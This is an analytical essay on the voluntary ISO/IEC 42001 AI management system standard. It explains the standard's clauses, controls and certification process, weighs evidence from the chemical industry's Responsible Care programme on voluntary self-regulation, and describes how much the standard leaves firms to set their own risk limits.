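# The limits of ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary standard for managing AI risk

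## What ISO/IEC 42001 is and how certification works

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives, roles and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. An organisation that adopts the standard can hire an outside company to audit it. If the organisation passes, the auditor can issue a certificate for it to show to customers and regulators. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work, not any particular model or product. Much of the debate about the standard is over how far good management is evidence that the AI itself is safe.

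### Management systems and product tests

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a management system as the interacting elements an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs those processes. The best-known example is ISO 9001, which covers quality. DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* describes it as a framework for consistently providing products and services that meet customer and regulatory requirements, and ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* reports that over one million organisations in 189 countries use it. A furniture maker with an ISO 9001 certificate has a way of agreeing what the customer ordered, checking the work against the order and handling complaints, but the certificate does not guarantee that its chairs are comfortable. ISO/IEC 27001 takes the same approach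 to information security. The organisation works out what threatens its information, chooses safeguards and keeps them under review, though intruders may still get in.

Under a product standard, by contrast, a laboratory tests a bicycle helmet by dropping it onto an anvil and measuring the shock that reaches the dummy head inside. The helmet fails if the shock exceeds a set limit. Another laboratory should get the same result, and neither needs to know how the manufacturer runs its factory.

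ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. The closest it comes to a product test is a control on verification and validation, under which the organisation defines its own measures for checking an AI system and specifies the criteria for using them. For example, a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants must, if it adopts this control, decide how to test the tool and document that decision. The standard sets no maximum error rate for the tool, so an auditor can find that the company skipped its own test but not that the tool failed one set by ISO. Certification doesn't cover anyone's personal expertise either. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the management system is what is assessed, even when the "organisation" is a sole trader.

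### Who wrote it, and for what

ISO/IEC 42001 was written by SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, which is ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology. According to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), JTC 1 created SC 42 by a resolution at its plenary in Vladivostok and appointed Wael William Diab, of the United States, as chair. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) gives two reasons for starting the project: to provide confidence to AI consumers and to make third-party audit and certification possible.

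The first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, on the 18th according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). IEC (2023) calls it the world's first AI management system standard. Its scope clause, available in the public preview at iTeh's *Information technology*, says the standard is intended to help an organisation "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly" while pursuing its own objectives, and meet applicable requirements and its obligations to interested parties. The standard applies to organisations of any size or type, so both the firm that builds a diagnostic tool and the hospital that buys it can use the standard. European standards bodies approved the text without changes in March 2026.

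### The requirements, clause by clause

The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and their numbers and titles match those of other management-system standards because ISO uses one harmonised structure for the whole family. An organisation that already runs ISO/IEC 27001 will find the skeleton familiar. Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), an identical national adoption, has the full wording, which comes down to this:

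- Clause 4, context: the organisation determines the internal and external issues that bear on its AI management system, its role towards each AI system (developer, provider, customer and so on) and the interested parties whose requirements matter. It then sets the scope of the management system. It must also determine, a little unexpectedly, whether climate change is a relevant issue.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management establishes an AI policy. It also assigns someone the responsibility and authority for keeping the system in conformity, and for reporting to top management on how it performs.
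- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets its own risk criteria, defines processes for assessing and treating AI risks and for assessing impacts on people, and establishes AI objectives, which should be measurable "if practicable".
- Clause 7, support: the organisation provides resources, makes sure that the people whose work affects its AI performance are competent, keeps evidence of that competence, and controls its documents.
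- Clause 8, operation: it carries out what it planned under clause 6, repeating the assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes are in prospect, and retains the results. It must also control relevant processes, products and services that come from outside.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: the organisation monitors and measures, conducts internal audits, and puts the results before top management for review. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, points out that the choice of what to monitor and measure is the organisation's.
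- Clause 10, improvement: when a nonconformity occurs (a failure to fulfil a requirement), the organisation corrects it, looks for the cause, checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and reviews whether the fix worked.

Most of the substance is in clause 6. Suppose the company with the screening tool worries that the tool marks down applicants who have gaps in their careers. It assesses the potential consequences for itself, individuals and society, and their realistic likelihood, to determine a level of risk, which it compares with its risk criteria. If the risk needs treatment, the company determines which controls are necessary. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, though according to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended effect. The company then compares its controls with the standard's own list, in Annex A, to verify that it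 has left out nothing necessary. It draws up a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

### Annex A, the Statement of Applicability and the impact assessment

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | One of them, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI systems |
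| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Put in place a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | Assess and document potential societal impacts |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Define verification and validation measures |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from |
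| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that use of a system matches its intended uses |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers |

Summaries, including BSI (2024), usually list nine control objectives, one for each heading. The annex contains ten, a minor difference that arises because A.6 has two objectives, one for managing responsible development and one for the stages of the life cycle.

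The most common verbs in the list are "define" and "document", but some controls require more. One on data quality requires the organisation to ensure that the data it uses meet its own written requirements, and another requires it to ensure that people use the system according to the intended uses in its documentation. An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls, and it can design its own. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, and the organisation can extend, modify or replace that guidance.

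The organisation records these choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists its necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. It can justify leaving a control out on the grounds that the risk assessment did not show it to be necessary, or that no external rule requires it. Two certified organisations can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and asking for the Statement can help a customer find out what a certificate covers in practice. The customer may not get all of it, since the organisation only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

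The AI system impact assessment has the least precedent in ISO 9001 of any part of the standard. It is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. The organisation has to consider deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, in the technical and social setting where the system will run. For the screening tool, that means asking what happens to rejected applicants, or to existing staff if an employer uses the tool to rank them for redundancy. Davies expects many organisations to merge the exercise with the data protection impact assessments they already conduct, because the aims are so similar. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. Under the standard, no result, however bad, automatically bars deployment, and the organisation decides using its own risk criteria.

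### The certification chain

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations against them, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is wrong. ISO states on its certification page that it issues no certificates and that nobody may use its logo in connection with one. Certification bodies are the companies that audit organisations against a standard and issue certificates in their own name. The rules for these bodies are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which IEC (2015) describes as covering the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems of all types.

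Accreditation bodies formally recognise certification bodies as competent and impartial. There is usually one to a country, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States. To grant and maintain accreditation, they inspect a certification body's records on auditor competence, impartiality, planning and follow-up, and sometimes observe its auditors during an audit, according to IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work under an international arrangement, and UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* summarises the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement until the end of 2025. On 1 January 2026 a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over the roles of the IAF and its counterpart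 for laboratories. ANAB expects the old marks to remain in use until at least January 2029, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

So each level checks the one beneath it. Only the certification body, though, examines the organisation's AI management system directly.

### The three-year cycle

An audit begins with an application that sets out the scope the organisation wants certified, its sites, its outsourced processes and any consultants who helped it build the system. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, describes the two-stage initial audit that follows. In stage 1 the auditors review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, including whether it is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2 they visit the site and use interviews, observation and records to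 evaluate whether the system works in practice. They write up each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it, but must not suggest the cause or the remedy, which the organisation has to work out itself.

The organisation must correct any major nonconformities before the certification body can grant a certificate; for minor ones, a corrective action plan is enough. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The people who make the final decision must not have carried out the audit.

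The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. Surveillance audits, which are shorter checks, take place in the first and second years, the first within twelve months of the decision. A recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires, and the cycle then repeats. Some certification bodies had been issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rules this out by requiring the certificate to show the date on which the three-year cycle ends.

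Every certification audit report must include a disclaimer that auditors work from a sample of the available information. IAS also notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

### Certified, self-declared and unaccredited claims

An organisation that advertises conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 may hold a certificate from an accredited certification body, or from one that no accreditor has checked. Or it may have assessed itself against the standard and concluded that it conforms, which is a self-declaration and involves no outside auditor.

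Opinions differ on unaccredited certificates. Denise Robitaille, an auditor writing for the IAF, compares them to wallpaper, though she allows that some unaccredited auditors do good work. She considers a self-declaration weak but at least honest, and objects to the term "self-certification" because it suggests an audit that never took place. ISO is milder. It recommends checking for accreditation, but adds that accreditation is not compulsory and that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. The IAF was the accreditors' association and had an interest in the stricter view. Even so, without accreditation, a buyer has to find out alone whether the auditors were competent and independent.

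A buyer can check fairly easily whether a certificate is accredited. An accredited certificate normally shows the accreditation body's mark beside the certification body's. The IAF CertSearch database lists only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. The buyer can also ask the certification body directly.

### Companion standards

Four other documents come up repeatedly alongside ISO/IEC 42001. The last two date from 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*.

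- ISO/IEC 22989 sets out AI concepts and terminology, and is the only document that ISO/IEC 42001 lists as a normative reference.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, including how much risk an organisation is willing to take.
- ISO/IEC 42005 deals with AI system impact assessment.
- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

### The case for the standard

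Supporters often make their case in broad terms. When the standard was released, SC 42 chair Diab said it would enable certification, raise consumer confidence and allow "broad responsible adoption of AI", as ANSI (2024) reports. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001* promises better traceability, transparency and reliability. Neither statement is backed by measured results, and BSI sells both the document and audits against it. A more concrete argument starts from the problems organisations have without an AI management system. *What you need to know about ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, from DQS, which also sells audits, lists the usual gaps: nobody is responsible for AI governance, critical design decisions are not written down, and business units run "shadow AI" projects out of sight.

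The standard addresses the lack of a clear owner by requiring top management to assign responsibility for the management system to a specific person. An organisation that adopts the relevant controls also divides responsibility for an AI system among itself, its suppliers and its customers. When the screening tool starts rejecting the wrong people, someone is then responsible for dealing with it, and the vendor and the employer have less room to blame each other.

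Risk assessments, impact assessments, test criteria and event logs give outsiders records to examine after the fact. A company that accepts a risk must document how it assessed the risk, and its managers must approve the risk that remains. An internal critic, a customer or an investigator can compare that record with what later happened, which is hard to do with a published statement of AI principles.

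Supporters also value the standard's process for correcting faults. Built In's *Understanding ISO 42001* recommends the regular cycle of monitoring, evaluation and corrective action as a way to keep up with emerging risks. When there is a nonconformity, the organisation must repair the damage, find the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere, and keep evidence of what it did. Failing to do this is a further nonconformity, which an auditor may find at the next audit, due within a year.

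## What follows from its being voluntary

### No duty to adopt, certify or stay

No organisation has to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 just because the standard exists. Its introduction, which iTeh reproduces, calls adoption "a strategic decision for an organization". Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC 08 2026* (2026), a technical notice from Italy's accreditation body, also describes the standard as voluntary, but notes that the EU's AI Act requires some form of management system for high-risk AI.

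An organisation that adopts the standard doesn't have to seek certification either. It can work through the requirements without telling anyone. If it wants to demonstrate conformity, JIPDEC's *AIのリスクマネジメントと AI マネジメントシステム（AIMS）認証の最新動向* (2026), a Japanese seminar paper, lists an audit by a customer as an option alongside self-declaration and certification. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, advises that following the standard without a certificate may be enough, depending on how much risk the business will accept.

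A certified organisation can also give up its certification without a regulator's permission. It can let the certificate expire at the end of the three-year cycle or ask the certification body to end it sooner.

The scheme has its own sanction. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body suspends a certificate when, for example, the organisation persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses its surveillance audits. If the organisation does not fix the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. DNV's *Certificato di sistema di gestione*, issued to an Italian technology company for a different standard, includes a warning that breaking the certification conditions may invalidate it. The certification body cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market, so the company with the applicant-screening tool can keep selling it after losing its certificate.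 How much the loss hurts the company depends on whether anyone was relying on the certificate.

### How many organisations have certified

Probably a few hundred organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, though nobody has a good count. NovelVista, a training company, puts the worldwide figure at about 350 by mid-2026. That number is a rough guide at best, because it comes from unnamed industry compilations and, as NovelVista notes, ISO keeps no official total. Over a million organisations are certified to ISO 9001.

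The usual source for such figures is the ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates. According to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), it covers only certificates from accredited certification bodies, which leaves out unaccredited certificates and self-declarations. Global STD's infographic *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The survey is also an unreliable guide to growth in the standards it does cover. Mesopartner points out that important certification bodies in several countries, including Japan, the UK and the US, did not take part in the survey for 2019. In earlier years, some certification bodies also reported the number of certificates when ISO had asked for the number of sites, although one certificate can cover several sites. ISO began to fix this in 2018 by asking for the two figures separately.

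The accreditors' database, IAF CertSearch, records certifications, sites and certified entities separately. After the IAF required certification bodies to upload their records, they added more than 1.4 million certifications over the twelve-month transition, bringing the total across all standards to over 2.55 million (IAF, 2025). But IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* notes that the ISO Survey may include certification bodies that are missing from the database, so the two sources may differ.

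The recent start of accredited certification in several countries helps explain why the ISO/IEC 42001 figure is so low. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certification body to gain UKAS accreditation for the standard, almost two years after the standard was published. In Japan, the accreditation body ISMS-AC accredited its first two certification bodies in January 2026. Four more were still waiting for accreditation on ANAB's list of applicants, which has entries up to late September 2026. These accreditation records count certification bodies, not the organisations they have certified.

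A slow start doesn't mean the standard has failed. The number of Japanese organisations with information security certificates rose from 144 to 8,470 over 24 yearly counts (ISMS-AC, 2026).

### Who certifies, and why

The organisations that announce certificates tend to sell to other organisations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four named AI services, and presents it as assurance for the customers who build on them. BSI (2026) certified Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy. ACM Cert's *Certificato N. IT26-08316* (2026) went to EY Advisory in Italy for work ranging from designing AI systems to monitoring them. It gives the date of the Statement of Applicability behind it, so a customer knows which version to ask for. These are only the publicised cases, and companies rarely announce that a certificate has lapsed.

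The law firm Clayton Utz is the most explicit about its reasons for seeking certification. Its head of AI, Simon Newcomb, says in *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) that clients increasingly ask how the firm manages the risks of AI, and that the certificate is "part of our answer". He also says that the auditor found the firm's arrangements to operate "at the highest levels of best practice". A certificate can't show that, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no grades and a firm that only just conforms gets the same certificate as an excellent one.

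Buyers' demands also matter for standards in general. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses, many of them from small and European organisations. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards of any kind, and regulation and supplier requirements helped justify their everyday use. For AI, ISACA cites a 2025 compliance benchmark report by CSA in which 76% of organisations planned to pursue frameworks like ISO/IEC 42001 soon. That figure measures intentions, and it seems high given an estimate of 350 certificates.

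### Two accounts of who joins

An employer choosing a screening tool cannot see how carefully each vendor tested its product. On one account, careful vendors certify so that buyers can tell them apart from careless ones. Certification costs less for a firm that already assesses its risks and keeps records than for one that has to start doing so. If the difference is large enough, only careful firms will find certification worthwhile, and a buyer can treat the certificate as evidence of care. Economists call this signalling. If this account is right, certified firms were better than uncertified ones before they certified, whether or not certification improved them.

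The other account is adverse selection. The firms with the most to hide gain the most from a good reputation, so they join if the scheme cannot keep them out. Membership also gives them some protection after an accident, because they can say they followed accepted practice. Once outside pressure has eased, they may put in less effort (moral hazard). On this account, members start out worse than non-members and then improve at the same rate or more slowly.

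Which account fits a given scheme depends a good deal on how hard it is for a careless firm to join. Researchers have tested the question in the chemical industry.

### The evidence from Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every CMA member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes told firms what processes to have and left them to choose their own targets. Firms assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the CMA had never expelled a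 firm for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the emissions reports that US law requires from manufacturing plants. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would be expected to emit in a given year, given its number of employees and its line of business:

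relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and asked which firms joined and how quickly they improved.

The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than their peers, as adverse selection predicts. There was no sign that dirty firms later joined the programme in large numbers, or that clean firms left.

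Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which essentially compare each firm with itself over time. Most members belonged for the whole period, so this method could detect an effect only from the few that joined or left. King and Lenox therefore warn against insisting that the programme slowed members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

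King and Lenox also caution that members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier than they were. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it.

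Later studies tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect the result at the plant. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's findings with those of King and Lenox as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive. They also cite studies that found other voluntary programmes did reduce pollution, and call the academic debate substantial.

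*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that participation improved safety. One programme can apparently fail on pollution but help with accidents, possibly because an explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

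These results don't apply directly to ISO/IEC 42001, because Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association and had no compulsory outside audit in the years King and Lenox studied. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it made independent certification mandatory only in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report and says that his research with Lenox had a direct role in reforming the programme. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has had an outside audit from the start, which should make it harder for careless firms to join. Two separate questions are whether the audit is demanding enough to deter them and how certification has affected performance under older management-system standards.

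The study would also be hard to repeat for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both groups to report their emissions. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable register of the harm done by AI systems, so buyers have no such data for comparing certified AI firms with the rest.

### When buyers insist

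King and Lenox concluded that voluntary schemes may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a firm is doing and punish it for doing badly. King later added that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation. Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that customers can play this role. An employer can refuse to consider screening tools from uncertified vendors, or make keeping the certificate a term of the contract. The standard is then effectively compulsory for that employer's vendors, because losing the certificate means losing the sale, and the certification body's power to withdraw it becomes a serious threat.

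Customers can also pass this pressure down a supply chain by requiring their suppliers to impose the same terms on their own suppliers. ISACA says such "contractual flow-downs" are beginning, though it names no buyer that imposes them. Newcomb describes Clayton Utz's clients as asking about AI risk in general, and he does not say that any of them demanded a certificate.

I would expect purchasing conditions to have a side effect on the signal.

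Once every vendor needs a certificate to compete, having one no longer sets careful vendors apart. A vendor that certifies only to qualify for a contract also has a reason to do the minimum, for instance by keeping the scope small. A buyer can guard against this by reading the scope and asking for the Statement of Applicability, or by doing its own audit of the vendor if the contract allows one. These checks take more work than confirming that the vendor is certified.

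Some developers can refuse a customer's request for certification. The customer is in no position to insist if the developer's model is much better than the alternatives, or if the customer has already built its products around that model. Small businesses and individual users mostly accept standard terms without negotiating. A company that builds an AI system for its own use, such as ranking staff for redundancy, has no outside buyer to ask for a certificate.

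Buyers also have less reason to insist on the standard when the harm falls on somebody else. The employer that buys the screening tool may be happy with it even if it wrongly rejects applicants with career gaps, since the employer still fills its vacancies and saves time. The rejected applicants aren't customers, so they can't cancel the contract, and they may never learn that the tool was involved.

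Concern for the industry's reputation does not fill this gap. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by influencing public perception without addressing the underlying problem. Public bodies could demand more on behalf of people like the applicants, but only for the systems they buy. For other systems, protecting people who are not customers depends on the law or the developer's conscience.

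## What the standard leaves each organisation to decide

A company that seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification must choose which part of its business the AI management system covers, which risks it will tolerate, which controls it needs and how it will judge success. The standard requires the company to make these choices but puts few restrictions on them. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes in full, follows ISO's drafting convention, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that an organisation can depart from.

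### Scope

Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to determine the "boundaries and applicability" of its AI management system and to document the result. It must first consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, but can then set the boundary largely as it chooses. No clause requires the scope to include every AI system the organisation runs, or the riskiest one.

The standard's definitions allow a partial scope. If the organisation belongs to a larger entity, "organization" means only the part of that entity inside the scope, and "top management" means the people who direct that part. A group could therefore certify the division that makes its document-search tool and leave out the division that sells its applicant-screening tool. The head of the certified division would approve the AI policy, and the group's board might have no duties under the standard.

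Interested parties include, by definition, anyone affected by a decision or activity, so rejected applicants qualify. But under clause 4.2, the organisation also decides which interested parties are relevant to its management system and which of their requirements the system will address.

A company can choose which parts of its business to certify, but it has to meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 within that scope, so it can't certify a division and skip the internal audits there. Buying a model from a supplier doesn't remove its obligations either, because clause 8.1 requires it to control outside products and services that are relevant to the management system. A partial scope can be a sensible way for a large firm to start. It misleads mainly when a buyer sees the company's name on a certificate and assumes the certificate covers the product on offer.

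### Risk criteria

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that help it distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks. The clause itself sets no criteria or minimum. A note on how much risk to accept refers readers to two other standards, including ISO/IEC 23894. ISO describes that document as guidance that any organisation can customise, so the decision is still left to the organisation's own judgement.

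The standard requires an organisation to keep records of its risk assessment process and results, but doesn't list the risk criteria among the required documents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a company seeking certification must compare its risks against both its risk criteria and its AI objectives. It would be hard to demonstrate this without having written the criteria down.

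The meaning of "risk" is partly up to the organisation. The standard defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, whereas the EU's AI Act defines it in terms of harm. A note to clause 6.1.1 lets the organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context, such as a safety definition from its sector. The risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 also depends on the organisation's goals, because it identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives".

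The same clause requires a company to assess the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The company decides how much weight to give those consequences. For example, the maker of the screening tool has to consider what happens to a qualified applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects, but it may rate that outcome as "minor" on a scale it designed itself.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of three governance frameworks, concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or, in the EU, law. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for AI risk, states that the standard has no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no method for scoring a particular system's risk. One company's "medium" risk may therefore be another's "high", and a buyer comparing two companies' risk registers learns little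 unless both also share the scales they used.

Organisations also set their own risk criteria outside this standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management typically bases these criteria on an explicit method for determining a tolerable level of risk, while frontier AI developers mostly use thresholds of model capability. ISO/IEC 42001 is compatible with both approaches but does not require either.

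### Controls

An organisation can exclude single controls or whole control objectives in its Statement of Applicability, either for the entire management system or for specific AI systems, as long as it documents its reasons. It doesn't have to record or justify which parts of the guidance in Annex B it follows.

A company that excludes a control must still meet any main clause that imposes the same requirement. It could try to drop the four controls on impact assessment, but clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 would still require it to define an assessment process, carry out the assessments and keep the results. No main clause duplicates the controls on testing, deployment and event logs, so the company's justification for excluding those matters more.

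Under a note to the definition of the Statement of Applicability, the organisation has to document every risk it identifies, and the Statement has to reflect those risks and the controls that address them. A company therefore can't leave out a serious risk it has identified, but if it fails to identify the risk, the Statement will still look complete.

The standard's definition of a control includes the caveat that "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective, and clause 8.3 requires it to verify its treatment plan and revise the parts that fail. But the organisation decides what effect each control should have. If the screening company's control is a human reviewer for every rejection, the company can tell whether the control is working only after deciding how many bad rejections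 the reviewer should catch.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI in physical systems such as industrial plants, argues that a control that formally exists may give little assurance if staff apply it inconsistently or nobody monitors it. The proposal would grade each practice for maturity and require a higher grade where failure would do more damage. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such grades.

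### Objectives and measures of success

Clause 6.2 requires an organisation to document AI objectives that are consistent with its AI policy, and to plan who will do what to achieve them, by when, and how it will evaluate the results. Annex C lists possible objectives, including fairness, safety and privacy, but the annex is only informative, and the organisation decides which objectives are relevant.

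Under clause 9.1, each organisation decides what to monitor and measure, and how and when to do it. It must keep evidence of the results and use methods that "ensure valid results". No clause specifies a quantity that every organisation must measure. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which the organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a modest plan is easier to carry out effectively than an ambitious one.

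*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how one firm made some of these choices. TVS SCS UK was implementing the standard around an in-house AI assistant, building on its existing information security system. Its main evaluation objective was to understand what staff in different roles needed and how the assistant could best support them. The firm intended its metrics to measure the assistant's effectiveness and to serve as a starting point for other performance and safety measures. This is a reasonable way to begin with an office assistant, but it also shows that a firm can start with usefulness and come to safety measures later.

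### No pass mark for the AI system

Under control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, each organisation sets its own tests and the rules for using them. The control specifies no error rate or required test result.

The guidance in Annex B is more detailed than critics sometimes acknowledge. It covers the choice of test data, release criteria and a plan for evaluating risks to people, and notes that an organisation's reliability and safety requirements can include "acceptable error rates". It also recommends evaluating the system against the documented criteria. If the system doesn't meet them, the organisation should reconsider or manage deficiencies in the system's intended use, its performance requirements and how the organisation handles effects on people. The organisation can apparently do this by relaxing the performance requirement.

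The guidance on monitoring a system in use works the same way. Its example is the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into two groups:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

An organisation can decide that F1, on which a perfect system scores 1, suits its purpose and "then establish an F1 value that the AI system is expected to meet". The guidance suggests consulting domain experts and looking at how well existing non-AI practices perform, but it doesn't specify a value. No clause caps the harm a system may do, whether in injuries, wrongful refusals or money lost.

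This follows ISO's general policy. An undated edition of ISO's *Annex SL*, the drafting rules for management-system standards, advises that such a standard should not include test methods or performance levels ("setting of limits") for an organisation's products. The Chartered Quality Institute reports that the May 2021 revision of *Annex SL* applied to the development of ISO 42001, and the finished text is consistent with the older advice. A certificate therefore doesn't attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

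### Two firms, one model

Suppose two firms use the same model to answer customers' questions. Each runs it on the same 1,000 test cases, and it gives harmful advice in 30 of them, or 3%. That rate exceeds the 1% limit one firm has set but is within the other firm's 5% limit.

The strict firm does not accept the risk, so it has to choose a treatment, such as blocking certain topics or passing them to a human, then apply it and verify that it works. The lenient firm accepts the risk because 3% is below its 5% limit. Its designated managers approve the remaining risk, and it keeps the records. If both firms follow their own procedures, both conform and can hold the same certificate.

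The two firms' customers face different levels of risk. If each firm handles 100,000 conversations a month and real conversations resemble the test cases, the lenient firm's customers receive about 3,000 harmful answers a month, and the strict firm's customers receive about 1,000 once it has reached its limit. The lenient firm could let its figure rise to 5,000 without breaking its own rule.

The strict firm also runs a greater risk of a nonconformity. Suppose it brings the rate down to 2% and launches without an approved exception to its documented release requirement of 1%. An auditor can record a nonconformity because the firm broke its own rule, while the lenient firm has a worse product but complies with its own limit. A company that mainly wants a smooth audit therefore has a reason to set limits it is sure to meet.

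That doesn't leave the auditor with nothing to say about the lenient firm. The text supports several objections:

- The firm may have no record of how it assessed the risk, or designated managers may not have approved the risk that remains.
- It may have considered its own legal bills but not what happens to a customer who follows the advice. Clause 6.1.2 requires both, and the firm also has to take its impact assessment into account.
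- Its AI policy may promise that the service will not endanger customers. Objectives have to be consistent with the policy, and a 5% limit may be hard to square with that promise.
- A law or contract may require something stricter. The AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.
- The limit may have been 1% until the result came in. The firm can change its criteria, but the assessment process has to be capable of producing consistent and comparable results, and a limit that moves to fit each test undermines that.

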